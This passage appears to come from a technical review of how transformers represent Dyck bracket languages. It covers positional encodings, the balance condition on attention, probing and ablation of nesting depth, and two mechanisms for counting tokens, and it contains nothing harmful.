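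Even with a start token, accuracy on Dyck-2 fell from about 94% at depth 10 to about 72% at depth 20. Yao and colleagues note that the attention pattern also becomes less regular as depth increases. Their explanation is that converting a depth into a distinct direction is hard to learn and to extend to unlimited depth.

Without a start token, accuracy on long strings improved as the number of bracket types increased. Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute this to their training data, where the strings for four bracket types included some that used fewer types. Hayakawa and Sato's later theory suggests another possible reason. A transformer can construct its own start signal when the first two symbols differ, which happens more often with more bracket types. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

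### Which positional encodings work on longer strings

Yao and colleagues tested whether transformers can learn an accurate solution that also works on strings up to twice as long as those in training. They trained causal transformers with one head per layer on Dyck-(8, 10) strings of up to 700 tokens, then tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400 tokens. They counted a closing bracket as correct if the model gave the right type more than 80% of the probability it assigned to all closing brackets.

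At the training lengths, models with at least two layers were nearly perfect with any of three position encodings: sine and cosine waves, learned vectors, or a single number proportional to the position. On the longer strings, only the single number kept accuracy near 100%, even in a model with ten layers. Yao and colleagues attribute the other encodings' lower accuracy to positions beyond 700, which did not occur in training, much as Bhattamishra and colleagues did for Shuffle-Dyck.

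The single number encoded position i as i/6000 for every string. It reached 0.117 in training and 0.233 in testing, so the test positions also went beyond the range seen in training. But a larger number still meant a later position, and the construction needs only that to choose the latest of several candidates.

However, Yao and colleagues added the wave and learned encodings to the token's embedding but gave the single number its own coordinate, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from keeping position separate from bracket type. The advantage also did not carry over to English text, where a model with the single number ended with a slightly higher error than one with learned vectors.

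The transformer needed less memory, as predicted. On the longer Dyck-(8, 10) strings, a two-layer transformer needed 20 coordinates per token to pass 90% accuracy, while an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, needed 40. To pass 95%, the transformer needed 30 and the LSTM needed 50. Yao and colleagues then varied the number of bracket types from 2 to 128 and the depth limit from 3 to 15. With at most 50 coordinates, the transformer stayed above 94% on the longer strings in every language. The LSTM fell below 80% in the three hardest cases, even at the training lengths.

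Hayakawa and Sato compared models with and without positional encodings on Dyck-8, training on strings of up to 700 tokens and testing on strings of up to 840. Models with encodings were more accurate at the training lengths but much worse on the longer strings, where models without them lost only a little accuracy. This agrees with the earlier results on Shuffle-Dyck, where the causal mask alone also worked best on longer strings.

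The start token made no noticeable difference in these experiments, although it had been decisive for Ebrahimi and colleagues. This may be partly because, with eight bracket types, the first two symbols usually differ, so the model can construct its own start signal from most strings. The two studies also measured success differently. Hayakawa and Sato averaged the probability of the correct closing bracket, whereas Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a whole string as wrong if the model made a single error, which makes occasional mistakes far more visible.

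Neither Yao and colleagues nor Hayakawa and Sato report looking for the depth angles in their trained models. The attention maps from Ebrahimi and colleagues do not show whether a head finds its target by comparing depths.

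## Many attention patterns that solve the same bracket language

Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a model can predict closing brackets almost perfectly without any head that attends to the top of the stack. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, by Wen, Li, Liu and Risteski, explains that this is possible because a very wide range of attention patterns can solve a bounded Dyck language. The value vectors and the feed-forward layer can compensate for differences in attention. The "myopic" methods of the title examine one part of a network, such as one head's attention map or one weight matrix, without considering the rest.

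### Matched pairs have to cancel

Wen and colleagues analyse two-layer transformers that predict the next symbol in Dyck-(k, D). Their main assumption is that the first layer is minimal, meaning that its output at each bracket depends only on the bracket's type and nesting depth. The second layer therefore receives the same input for any two brackets with the same type and depth, wherever they occur in the string.

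A pair that has already closed doesn't affect which symbols may come next. After `(`, `([]` or `([][]`, the stack holds only `(` and the legal next symbols are the same. The balance condition requires the second layer to respect this, so the two brackets of a matched pair must cancel in their effect on later predictions. Let o be an opening bracket at depth d, c its partner at depth d − 1, and q the current symbol. If $s_{qo}$ and $s_{qc}$ are the attention scores from q to the two brackets, and $v_o$ and $v_c$ are their value vectors, the condition is

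$$e^{s_{qo}}\, v_o + e^{s_{qc}}\, v_c = 0$$

Softmax also divides both terms by a common total. This makes no difference here because layer normalization removes common factors. (It also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so strictly the sum only has to be zero after that subtraction.)

The condition matters only when q is a closing bracket that leaves another bracket open. If q is an opening bracket, it is the top of the stack, so q determines which closing bracket may follow. If q brings the depth to zero, no closing bracket may follow.

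The value vectors are the same for every q. The two terms can therefore cancel for every q only if the ratio of their weights never changes, which means that for any two such symbols q and q′,

$$s_{qo} - s_{qc} = s_{q'o} - s_{q'c}$$

The scores can otherwise vary freely. Wen and colleagues prove that a network of this kind must meet the condition to generate the language at every length. They also prove that for any scores that meet it, some choice of values and feed-forward layer solves the task.

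The converse depends on a slightly unusual architecture, which normalizes the attention output before combining it with the current symbol's vector. It fails for the standard layer in GPT models, probably because that layer adds the two vectors before normalizing, so normalization cannot restore a signal that shrinks as the string grows.

### Why a small leftover eventually causes errors

The proof that balance is necessary resembles the pumping lemma, a classical argument in formal language theory that repeats part of a string without changing whether the string is legal. Bounded Dyck languages limit depth but not length, so one can insert any number of matched pairs.

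The strings `([][]…[]` and `[[][]…[]` differ only in their first symbol, so the next closing bracket must be `)` in the first and `]` in the second. Suppose the first symbol contributes (1, 0) to the attention output if it is `(` and (0, 1) if it is `[`, and each inserted pair leaves a small remainder of (0.1, 0.1) instead of cancelling. Normalization keeps only the direction of the sum.

| Inserted pairs | Sum if first symbol is `(` | Sum if first symbol is `[` | Angle between the sums |
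|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 90° |
| 10 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 37° |
| 1,000 | (101, 100) | (100, 101) | 0.6° |

As the number of pairs grows, both sums approach the direction of the remainder. The feed-forward layer computes a continuous function, so it eventually gives nearly the same prediction for both strings, and at least one of those predictions is wrong. The network can therefore work at every length only if the remainder is exactly zero.

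A model that only has to handle strings up to some length needs only approximate balance. With a remainder of 0.001 in each coordinate, the angle would still be 37° after 1,000 pairs, so handling a hundred times as many pairs requires a remainder a hundred times smaller. Wen and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is accurate with up to N inserted pairs, the remainder can be at most a constant divided by N, relative to the useful signal. The constant depends on how sharply the feed-forward layer can respond to small changes, because a very sensitive layer could separate almost identical directions.

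### Generating the language with uniform attention

Uniform attention meets the balance condition because all its scores are equal. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer with uniform attention, a causal mask and a start token can generate a bounded Dyck language at any length without positional encodings. The first layer computes depth by averaging, and the second collects information about every bracket so far. The feed-forward part then determines which closing bracket is legal.

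For example, the second layer can have one coordinate for each combination of bracket type and depth. An opening bracket adds 1 to the coordinate for its own type and depth. A closing bracket subtracts 1 from the coordinate its partner added to, which is for the same type but one level deeper than the closing bracket's own depth. The table shows the running totals for `[()[]` with two types and a depth limit of 2.

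| Position | Symbol | Depth | Round, depth 1 | Square, depth 1 | Round, depth 2 | Square, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | `(` | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | `)` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | `[` | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | `]` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each row lists the brackets that are still open, so the totals describe the whole stack. After position 4 the depth is 2, and only square brackets have a nonzero total at that depth, so `]` is legal. A bracket's depth is its place in the stack, so a separate counter for each type and depth keeps the order of the open brackets, which one counter per type would lose.

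The head outputs these totals divided by the number of tokens, and layer normalization removes that factor. At most D of the totals are 1 at any time, and the start token can contribute one more nonzero coordinate so that the vector is never zero. Ignoring mean subtraction, each nonzero coordinate is then at least 1/√(D + 1) after normalization, however long the string is. For a depth limit of 10, this bound is 0.30.

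This method needs a wide network. The version in the table needs kD coordinates for the totals, and the proof by Wen and colleagues uses a width that grows with k²D². Hayakawa and Sato later reduced the width to log k, but their network finds the correct bracket with nearly hard attention.

### Different attention maps for the same computation

The same network can have a very different attention map. Suppose every closing bracket gets three times the attention weight of the other tokens, and its value vector is a third as long as before. In `[()[]` with a start token, uniform attention gives all six tokens a weight of 1/6. The new pattern gives 0.3 to each of the two closing brackets and 0.1 to each of the other four tokens. A closing bracket still cancels its partner, because 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1. The output is 0.6 times what it was before, and normalization removes this factor.

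The network makes exactly the same predictions as the uniform one, although someone who looked only at the attention map would conclude that the head focuses on closing brackets. The factor of three was arbitrary, and each combination of bracket type and depth can have its own randomly chosen factor. A second layer can therefore have an almost random-looking attention pattern and still work perfectly.

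The theorem doesn't allow strictly stack-like attention. In `()(()`, the top of the stack is the opening bracket at position 3. The opening bracket at position 1 has already been matched, but it has the same type and depth, so after a minimal first layer it must get the same attention weight. The two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues avoids this tie because its second layer also receives each bracket's position. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the best-known handwritten solution. It shows that many solutions exist within the class of networks it covers, but not how many exist when the second layer has positions.

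### How little a single weight matrix reveals

Wen and colleagues also prove a theorem about weight matrices that applies to transformers in general. It concerns pruning, which means setting some individual weights to zero and leaving the others unchanged. If a transformer with random weights is sufficiently larger than a given target transformer, then with high probability it can be pruned to closely imitate the target.

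The theorem also covers two targets that compute different functions, such as one that generates a bracket language and one that does something unrelated. It implies that, for any one weight matrix in the large random network, there are with high probability two prunings that imitate the two targets and are identical on that matrix. A method that examines only this matrix therefore cannot determine which function the pruned network computes.

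This result shows that a single matrix may not reveal what function a model computes, but it is weaker evidence about trained models. Training doesn't produce networks by pruning random weights, and the theorem doesn't show how often two trained models share a matrix but compute different functions. A matrix could still be informative in practice, for example if training tends to give it the same role in every model, but only experiments can establish that.

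### What different training runs produced

Wen and colleagues tested whether training produces varied solutions by training two-layer transformers on Dyck-(2, 4) from different random seeds. The models they examined reached at least 97% accuracy, but their second-layer attention patterns differed between models and typically did not focus on the last unmatched opening bracket.

The researchers measured how far apart two attention maps were by summing the squared differences between their corresponding entries. They averaged this over pairs drawn from 40 trained models on the string `[[[[]]](((())))`.

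| Models compared | Average variation |
|---|---|
| Trained with a linear positional encoding | 2.20 |
| Trained without positional encoding | 2.27 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| Trained with a fixed minimal first layer | 0.24 |

The trained models' attention patterns thus differed from each other almost as much as random patterns do. But two patterns can differ much more than that. Random patterns are usually fairly close on this measure because they spread their weight over many positions. A perfectly stack-like pattern and a uniform one would differ by more than 10 on the same string, so the averages would have been much higher if the models had been evenly split between those two solutions.

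The value of 0.24 is harder to reconcile with the theory. The theorem most closely describes models with a fixed minimal first layer and allows them a huge range of attention patterns, yet these models learned very similar patterns from different seeds. Much of the variation in the ordinary models therefore seems to come from training both layers together. Changing the learning rate, or how the fixed layer encoded type and depth, still produced visibly different patterns, most of which were not stack-like. So training can reach many of the solutions the theorem permits, but changing only the random seed may not be enough to produce a different one.

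### Training a model to be balanced

If an imperfectly balanced model fails on long strings, training it to be better balanced might help. Wen and colleagues tested this with a contrastive regularizer, a penalty added to the training loss. The penalty grows with the difference between the model's outputs on a string and its outputs on the same string with a balanced string placed in front. For example, the predictions for `([])` should stay the same when `[]()` comes before it.

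Models trained with the penalty violated the balance condition less and were more accurate on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, longer than those in training. This is better evidence for the theory than the attention maps are, because the theory pointed to a specific change to training and that change had the expected effect.

When the researchers used prefixes of Dyck strings instead of complete strings, the amount of balance violation no longer predicted how well a model handled longer inputs. Balance rules out one cause of failure on long strings, but a model may still fail for other reasons, such as errors in computing depth.

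### Whether different patterns mean different algorithms

Two transformers can have different attention maps and still use the same algorithm. For example, tripling the attention weight on closing brackets and shrinking their values to compensate changes the map, but every bracket still contributes the same amount relative to the others.

The difference between uniform attention and attention to the top of the stack is more substantial. The uniform network brings information about the entire stack to the current position, and its feed-forward layer selects the top. In the construction of Yao and colleagues, the attention head selects the top bracket and brings back only that one. An experiment could distinguish the two with the prefixes `([()` and `[[()`. The top of the stack is the `[` at position 2 in both, but the bracket below it differs. This should change the second head's output in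 the uniform network but hardly affect it in Yao and colleagues' construction.

Some later models look much more like the construction of Yao and colleagues. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer models with one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10). The first layer used broad attention to compute depth, and the second used depth to attend to the most recent unmatched bracket. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) found stable attention to the top of the stack in the same language and in harder ones. But one of their extra training runs reached similar accuracy with a qualitatively different circuit, in which the first layer had the specialized attention.

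The size of the language may help explain the contrast with the results of Wen and colleagues. Storing the whole stack with one coordinate per type and depth takes 8 coordinates for Dyck-(2, 4) but 200 for Dyck-(20, 10). The models of Friedman and colleagues had 32 coordinates per token, so finding a single bracket by attention may have been much easier to learn than storing the whole stack. The studies also differ in their training data and positional encodings, and none of them tested this explanation.

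A simplified description of the head can be unreliable despite the resemblance. When Friedman and colleagues reduced the second layer's queries and keys to four dimensions, the model's predictions stayed almost the same on familiar bracket structures but often changed on unfamiliar ones.

### Looking at the whole network

Wen and colleagues criticize methods that interpret one component in isolation. They say this criticism doesn't conflict with circuit-level analysis, which traces how several components together produce a behaviour. In the example with reweighted closing brackets, the attention map alone is misleading, but multiplying each weight by its value vector reveals the cancellation. Their results also don't rule out using attention patterns as statistical clues, as Li and colleagues did to predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar strings.

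Several explanations may remain even when we consider the whole network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list and test every candidate explanation of a given kind. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can do this in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true but not both, or check separately for each of the two cases in which only one is true.

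Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal states and checking whether the output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both passed perfectly, and each matched several different sets of neurons. They also found many subnetworks that computed XOR on their own, and several consistent interpretations of a single subnetwork. Causal tests of a whole network can therefore fail to single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues note that this ambiguity may be acceptable if an explanation is meant to predict or control what a network does. They studied simple feed-forward networks without attention, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is in transformers.

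Conversely, explanations that look different can describe the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied this in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". They used an automated method to find the connections each model needs for this task, and repeated the search with tokens that are common or rare in the training text. This gave 75 circuits, 15 for each model.

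Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that structural differences alone don't show that two circuits work differently. Their search found circuits with different connections for common and rare tokens, but the connections selected for one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most groups achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search on the same group also gave different circuits. The method could detect real differences, because it found them in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules.

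That conclusion doesn't hold for every set of circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined how circuits change when researchers make different but defensible choices in the analysis, and found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test case by case whether two circuits are the same mechanism, for example by checking whether one can replace the other on inputs that neither was selected for. This is even harder for Wen and colleagues' bracket models because the varied attention patterns belong to separately trained networks. A head from one network can't simply be moved into another whose vectors encode bracket type and depth differently.

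## Which stack information trained models use

A probe can recover nesting depth from any activations that hold the counts of opening and closing brackets, whether or not the model uses depth. So researchers have also tried removing depth from trained models to see how their predictions change. In one study this ruined the predictions, and in another it made almost no difference.

### Reading depth from one-layer models

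In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained transformers on Dyck-1 and on Shuffle-Dyck with two, four and six bracket types. Each model had one layer with four heads and predicted the set of legal next symbols. Shuffle-Dyck-6 needs six counters, which the researchers treat as the depths of six stacks, so they trained one probe for each stack. Each probe predicted the depth of its stack at a given position from the 64 numbers that the layer outputs there. The probes ranged from linear maps to networks with six layers.

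As a control, Tiwari and colleagues trained the same probes on randomized depths. A probe that only memorized its training examples would do no better on real depths than on random ones. The probes trained on real depths, including the linear ones, were accurate, while the control probes stayed near chance. The gap between the two accuracies is called selectivity. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) lists the selectivity of linear probes as 49 percentage points on Dyck-1, and 69, 84 and 86 points for one stack each of Shuffle-Dyck-2, -4 and -6.

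Tiwari and colleagues suggest that depth is easier to read with more bracket types because each stack changes less often. The depth in Dyck-1 changes at every symbol, but each stack in Shuffle-Dyck-6 changes at about every sixth symbol. Another possible reason is that the stacks are shallower. Large depths are hard to tell apart after averaging, but the probe rarely has to do this with six types because a string of 50 brackets has only about eight of each.

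The researchers also tried their probes on a transformer whose weights were compiled from a short program for Dyck-1 instead of learned. The probes recovered the depth, so the method can find depth in a network known to compute it. The test doesn't rule out that a probe could also recover depth from a network that doesn't use it.

That error is a real possibility here because the task only requires the model to determine whether each depth is above zero. The averaging construction still produces a number that varies with depth, and a probe could detect that variation even if the rest of the model doesn't use it. Tiwari and colleagues don't claim that their models use the depths.

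### Removing depth just before the output

Singh took up that question with the same architecture, on Dyck-1 and on Shuffle-Dyck with up to eight bracket types. A linear probe has one weight vector for each possible depth. Singular value decomposition of these vectors gives the single direction w, of length 1, to which the probe's scores respond most strongly. Singh then removed this direction from the model's final hidden states:

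$$h' = h - \alpha\,(w \cdot h)\,w$$

With α = 0 the hidden state is unchanged, and with α = 1 it has no component along w. Only the decoder, the linear layer that turns hidden states into predictions, ran on the altered states.

On Shuffle-Dyck-6, accuracy at individual positions fell as α increased, and the share of strings with a correct prediction at every position fell to nearly 0%. Removing random directions had no effect. The whole-string score exaggerates the damage at individual positions. A model that was right at 90% of positions, with independent errors, would get only about 0.5% of 50-symbol strings entirely right.

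The decoder is simple enough to show what this experiment measures. It scores each symbol by taking the dot product of h with a fixed vector r and adding a constant. Removing w changes that score by

$$-(r \cdot w)(w \cdot h)$$

The score can change only if r has a component along w, so the collapse shows that the decoder relies on the direction the probe found. The decoder may not need exact depth, however, because a direction that separates depth 0 from all greater depths would be enough for this task, and a depth probe would probably respond to it strongly. Part of the collapse could come from removing the average value along w, which shifts every score by a constant and can push scores across the decision threshold.

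### Looking up the top of the stack

In Dyck-k with several bracket types, a model must also identify which bracket is on top of the stack. Sharma and colleagues trained transformers with two layers and one head per layer on Dyck-(20, 10), using 16, 32 or 64 coordinates per token. They also trained models with 64 coordinates on four harder languages, with up to 40 bracket types and depths up to 18. Their main measure was long-distance accuracy, the share of closing brackets the model got right among those at least ten positions after their opening bracket. The base models scored between 98.2% and 100%.

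The probes recovered three quantities with very different accuracy. A logistic-regression probe on the residual stream identified the type of the top bracket perfectly, even on strings longer or deeper than those in training. For depth, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 on strings like those in training, 0.38 on deeper ones and 0.18 on longer ones. For distance, the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that represents the nesting, the correlation was only 0.35 on strings like those in training, and the probe's squared error there was larger than that of always guessing the mean. Sharma and colleagues call all three quantities strongly decodable, which overstates the result for distance.

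The attention pattern was much clearer. The first layer spread its attention broadly, while the second put about 98% or more of its weight on the top of the stack, the open bracket that the next closing bracket must match. Uniform attention would have given that position a little over 1%. To test whether the models depend on this connection, the researchers set its attention score to minus infinity, so that softmax gave it no weight. The table shows long-distance accuracy before and after this change, along with the accuracy of guessing the bracket type at random.

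| Language | Weight on top of stack | Normal accuracy | With connection blocked | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 98.6% | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 98.3% | 99.8% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 99.0% | 99.9% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 98.3% | 99.9% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The average drop was 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for blocking a randomly chosen connection. The random comparison is a weak one because most other connections carry almost no weight. Blocking the main connection also distorts the others, because softmax scales up their weights to total 100%. If they shared 2% before, each weight becomes fifty times larger, and the head outputs a mixture of irrelevant brackets. But the blocked models did no better than guessing, so they evidently had no other working way to find the right bracket type.

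Sharma and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the network the opening bracket's type reaches the position that predicts the closing bracket. They changed one opening bracket to another type, which made the model predict the wrong closing bracket, and then copied activations from the original run into the altered one. At the predicting position, copying the residual stream had no effect at any point before the second layer's attention, but copying it after that attention always restored the correct prediction.

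### Removing depth after the lookup

Removing the depth directions from the residual stream of the harder models did not change long-distance accuracy. In the 64-coordinate base model, removing the two directions most useful to the distance probe did not lower accuracy either, while removing two random directions lowered it by 20 percentage points on average. Removing eight of the probe's directions lowered it by 1.5 points, compared with 49 points for eight random ones. A random direction usually overlaps a little with the directions the output layer uses, and the probe's directions evidently overlapped with them less.

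Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance can be read from the residual stream but are not necessary there. This seems to contradict Singh, but the two experiments have almost nothing in common except that both removed depth near the end of the network.

| | Singh | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Dyck-1 and Shuffle-Dyck | Dyck-(20, 10) and harder ones |
| What determines the legal closing brackets | Whether each depth is above zero | The type of the top bracket |
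| Layers | 1 | 2 |
| Measure | Strings with no errors | Correct type for distant pairs |
| Effect of removing depth | Nearly total loss | Almost none |

In Shuffle-Dyck, the output depends on whether each depth is above zero, so removing depth just before the output layer removes information that layer needs. In Dyck-(20, 10), a model can use depth to find the top bracket, as in the two-layer construction of Yao and colleagues. Once the second layer's attention has retrieved the bracket's type, the model no longer needs depth to choose the closing bracket, so removing depth at that point should not affect the choice.

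The model may still need depth at the output for other decisions, such as whether it has reached the limit of 10 or whether the string may end. Long-distance accuracy doesn't measure either decision. Patching can't show what role depth plays either, because changing a bracket's type leaves the depth the same at every position.

Another experiment by Sharma and colleagues suggests that the second layer uses this information to direct its attention. They translated the probes' directions into the second layer's queries and keys and removed them there. Attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops, as the construction of Yao and colleagues would predict, since it compares the depth in the query with the depth in each key. Keeping only these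 directions also damaged the attention, so the lookup must depend on other information too, such as the order of the brackets.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from blocking the connection. Sharma and colleagues do not report removing random directions from the queries and keys for comparison, and removing eight random directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by 49 points. Some of the lost attention may therefore come from removing any eight dimensions.

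A more specific test would give the second layer the wrong depth. In `([{[]`, the depth after the last symbol is 3, so the head should attend to `{`. In `()([]`, which has the same length and last symbol, the depth is 1. The test would copy the first layer's output at the last position from the run on `()([]` into the run on `([{[]`. If the head finds its target by depth, its attention should move to the `(` at position 1, and the predicted closing bracket should change from `}` to `)`.

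### Why removing one direction is a poor test

Both depth experiments assume that removing a probe's directions also removes the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this by training a new probe after the removal. In a four-layer transformer trained to report nesting depth in Dyck-2, a probe on the first layer was 100% accurate. After Jiang removed that probe's direction, a new probe trained on what was left was also 100% accurate.

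Suppose a network stores a value y in two coordinates, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can still read y. The network's accuracy collapses if the rest of the network uses the first coordinate, and doesn't change if it uses the second. Since y is still available in both cases, neither result shows whether the network needs it.

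Singh takes the sharp collapse as a sign that the model has no other encoding of depth that could partly compensate. Jiang's result undermines this inference. The decoder's weights are fixed, so it cannot switch to a second encoding even if one exists. The collapse still shows that the trained decoder relies on that direction.

The doubt is more serious for the null result of Sharma and colleagues because of an experiment in their appendix. They also removed the direction that their probe found for the type of the top bracket, and this had a much smaller effect than blocking attention. They infer that the models use the top of the stack in the attention pattern rather than in the residual stream. But the output layer receives only the residual stream, so a model that still predicts the right closing bracket must have the bracket's type there. The removal must have left most of that information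 in place, and removing the depth directions may likewise have left most of the depth information in place.

The number of bracket types probably matters here. One direction can separate two types. Jiang trained transformers on Dyck-2 to predict either the top bracket or the next closing bracket, and removing a single probe direction reduced their accuracy above chance by 72% and 95%, respectively. With twenty types, a linear output layer needs more than one direction to tell them apart reliably.

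Jiang proposes a more thorough removal, using a published method called iterative nullspace projection. The researcher trains a linear probe, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then removes all these directions from the running model and compares the damage with that from removing a random set of the same size. In the Dyck-2 depth model, removing 32 of the first layer's 128 dimensions this way eliminated 83% of the accuracy above chance, while removing random dimensions eliminated 4%.

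Some information about depth remained even after 100 of the 128 dimensions were removed, since a new probe was still right 31% of the time, where chance is 9%. Removing 100 random dimensions also eliminated 59% of the accuracy above chance, compared with 93% for the probes' directions, so the comparison at 32 dimensions is more informative. These models were also trained to output depth, so they would be expected to need it. Running the same procedure on the vectors that enter the second layer of a model trained to predict closing brackets would better test whether such a model needs depth to predict them.

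Jiang also found that the training target determines which stack information probes can read from a model. Jiang trained two sets of four-layer transformers on the same Dyck-2 strings, one to report the type of the top bracket and the other to report the depth. Probes for the top bracket were then tested on pairs of prefixes with the same bracket counts and the same last four symbols, so the probes could not use either to find the answer. In the third layer, the probes were 96% accurate on models trained to report the type and 54% accurate on models trained to report the depth, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can likewise solve Shuffle-Dyck without representing which bracket is on top of a combined stack, so results from models trained on it can't be applied to Dyck-k.

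The depth models provide further evidence for the averaging mechanism. All four first-layer heads had nearly the same attention pattern, close to uniform with slightly more weight on recent symbols. According to Jiang, the feed-forward layer then extracts the depth from this average.

### Stable attention in some models and varied attention in others

Sharma and colleagues' models attended to the top of the stack in all five languages, unlike most of the models that Wen and colleagues trained on Dyck-(2, 4).

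The stable pattern did not appear in every run. Sharma and colleagues trained three more models on Dyck-(20, 10) and two more on Dyck-(40, 18) from different random seeds, and they report that in one of these runs the first layer had the specialized attention instead of the second. This can't be the same algorithm with the layers swapped, because information about depth isn't available when a first-layer head computes its attention. The four models trained on harder languages all show the same pattern, but the training summary lists the same seed for all of them, so they are better evidence that the pattern holds across languages than across seeds.

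The same architecture behaved similarly when the researchers trained it on English-like sentences. The model had to match a verb to its subject across up to three phrases containing other nouns. In three of four runs, blocking the second layer's connection from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the first layer carried part of the information, and accuracy fell to chance only when the researchers blocked the connection in both layers.

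The number of bracket types is again a plausible reason for the difference from Dyck-(2, 4), because storing the whole stack takes more space when there are more types. With one coordinate for each type and depth, Dyck-(40, 18) would need 720 coordinates, while the models of Sharma and colleagues had at most 64, although a more compact encoding might fit. But Ebrahimi and colleagues found the same pattern in models trained on only two types, so it doesn't require many types.

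Depth is a less convincing explanation than the maximum depths of 4 and 10 suggest. The ordinary Dyck-(20, 10) test strings had an average depth of only about 1, so the models rarely had to handle a deep stack. The harder languages had higher maximum depths, but the base models showed the same attention pattern with lower ones.

Longer training doesn't seem to be necessary either. In the base model with 64 coordinates, attention to the top of the stack had stabilized by step 5,000 of 500,000, at about the same time as accuracy. Models with harder tasks took longer to learn them, and the one for Dyck-(40, 18) first exceeded 99% long-distance accuracy at the 150,000-step checkpoint. Longer training could still change the attention patterns on Dyck-(2, 4), where a model has more ways to succeed.

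These comparisons can't show what causes the difference, because the studies also used different positional encodings and training data. Sharma and colleagues always trained on at least 20 bracket types with a depth limit of at least 10, so they didn't test the range in which Wen and colleagues found varied attention patterns. An experiment would show where the attention becomes consistent if it trained one architecture on languages between Dyck-(2, 4) and Dyck-(20, 10), using several seeds for each language and changing only one factor at a time.

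## Two ways to count every token in a sequence

A bracket model often doesn't need exact counts, because the sign of the depth or the type of one open bracket is enough to choose the next symbol. In the histogram task, the model must output, at every position, the exact number of times that position's token appears in the sequence. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3.

Behrens and colleagues describe two ways a one-layer transformer can count tokens. In relation-based counting, attention compares tokens in pairs and a single direction encodes the count. In inventory-based counting, attention only mixes the tokens, and the feed-forward layer has a detector for each token in the alphabet.

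Each model has one attention head and no causal mask or positional encodings. The head combines the token embeddings directly, without a value matrix. At each position, the model then adds the result to the token's embedding and passes the sum to a feed-forward layer, which outputs a score for every possible count.

The examples below use an alphabet of four tokens, A to D. Each token has its own coordinate, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and B is (0, 1, 0, 0). The vectors must have at least as many coordinates as the alphabet has tokens, because with fewer, the counts of different tokens interfere with each other.

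### Relation-based counting

The simplest version leaves out softmax, so the head multiplies each embedding by its raw attention score and adds up the results. The start token's embedding is (1, 1, 1, 1), the sum of the four token embeddings. The scores are plain dot products, so every token has a score of 1 with the start token, 1 with any identical token (including itself) and 0 with any other token.

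At the first B in A B D D B B, the head adds up the start token and the three Bs, which gives (1, 4, 1, 1). Adding the position's own B gives (1, 5, 1, 1).

| Token | Vector after attention | Sum of coordinates | Sum minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 1, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| B | (1, 5, 1, 1) | 8 | 3 |
| D | (1, 1, 1, 4) | 7 | 2 |

In general, if the alphabet has T tokens and the current token occurs k times, the coordinates add up to T + k + 1. One hidden neuron can compute this sum and subtract T + 1, which leaves the count. (Behrens and colleagues subtract only T in their proof, which leaves k + 1, but the output layer can correct for that.)

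The output layer has one output for each possible count, and the model answers with the count whose output is highest. If the hidden neuron has the value h, the output for count c can be ch − c²/2. When h is 2, the outputs for counts 1, 2 and 3 are 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so the model answers 2.

With softmax, the count appears in the start token's attention weight. The start token and the k identical tokens each have a score of 1, and the other L − k tokens in a sequence of length L have a score of 0. The start token's weight is therefore

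$$a = \frac{e}{(k+1)\,e + (L-k)}$$

where e is about 2.718. In A B D D B B, this weight is 0.260 at the A, 0.224 at each D and 0.196 at each B. A token that occurs more often leaves less weight for the start token.

The same hidden neuron can read this weight. The coordinates of each ordinary embedding add up to 1, so it makes no difference to the sum which ordinary tokens receive the remaining weight. The start token's coordinates add up to T, so the coordinates of the head's output add up to

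$$aT + (1-a) = 1 + (T-1)\,a$$

The position's own token adds 1, which a bias of −1 removes. With four tokens in the alphabet, the neuron's value is 1.78 for a count of 1, 1.67 for a count of 2 and 1.59 for a count of 3. The values fall unevenly as the count rises, but the output layer only needs them to be different.

### Why softmax needs a start token

Without the start token, the head averages only ordinary tokens. Each ordinary token's coordinates add up to 1, so the average's coordinates also add up to 1, whatever the counts are.

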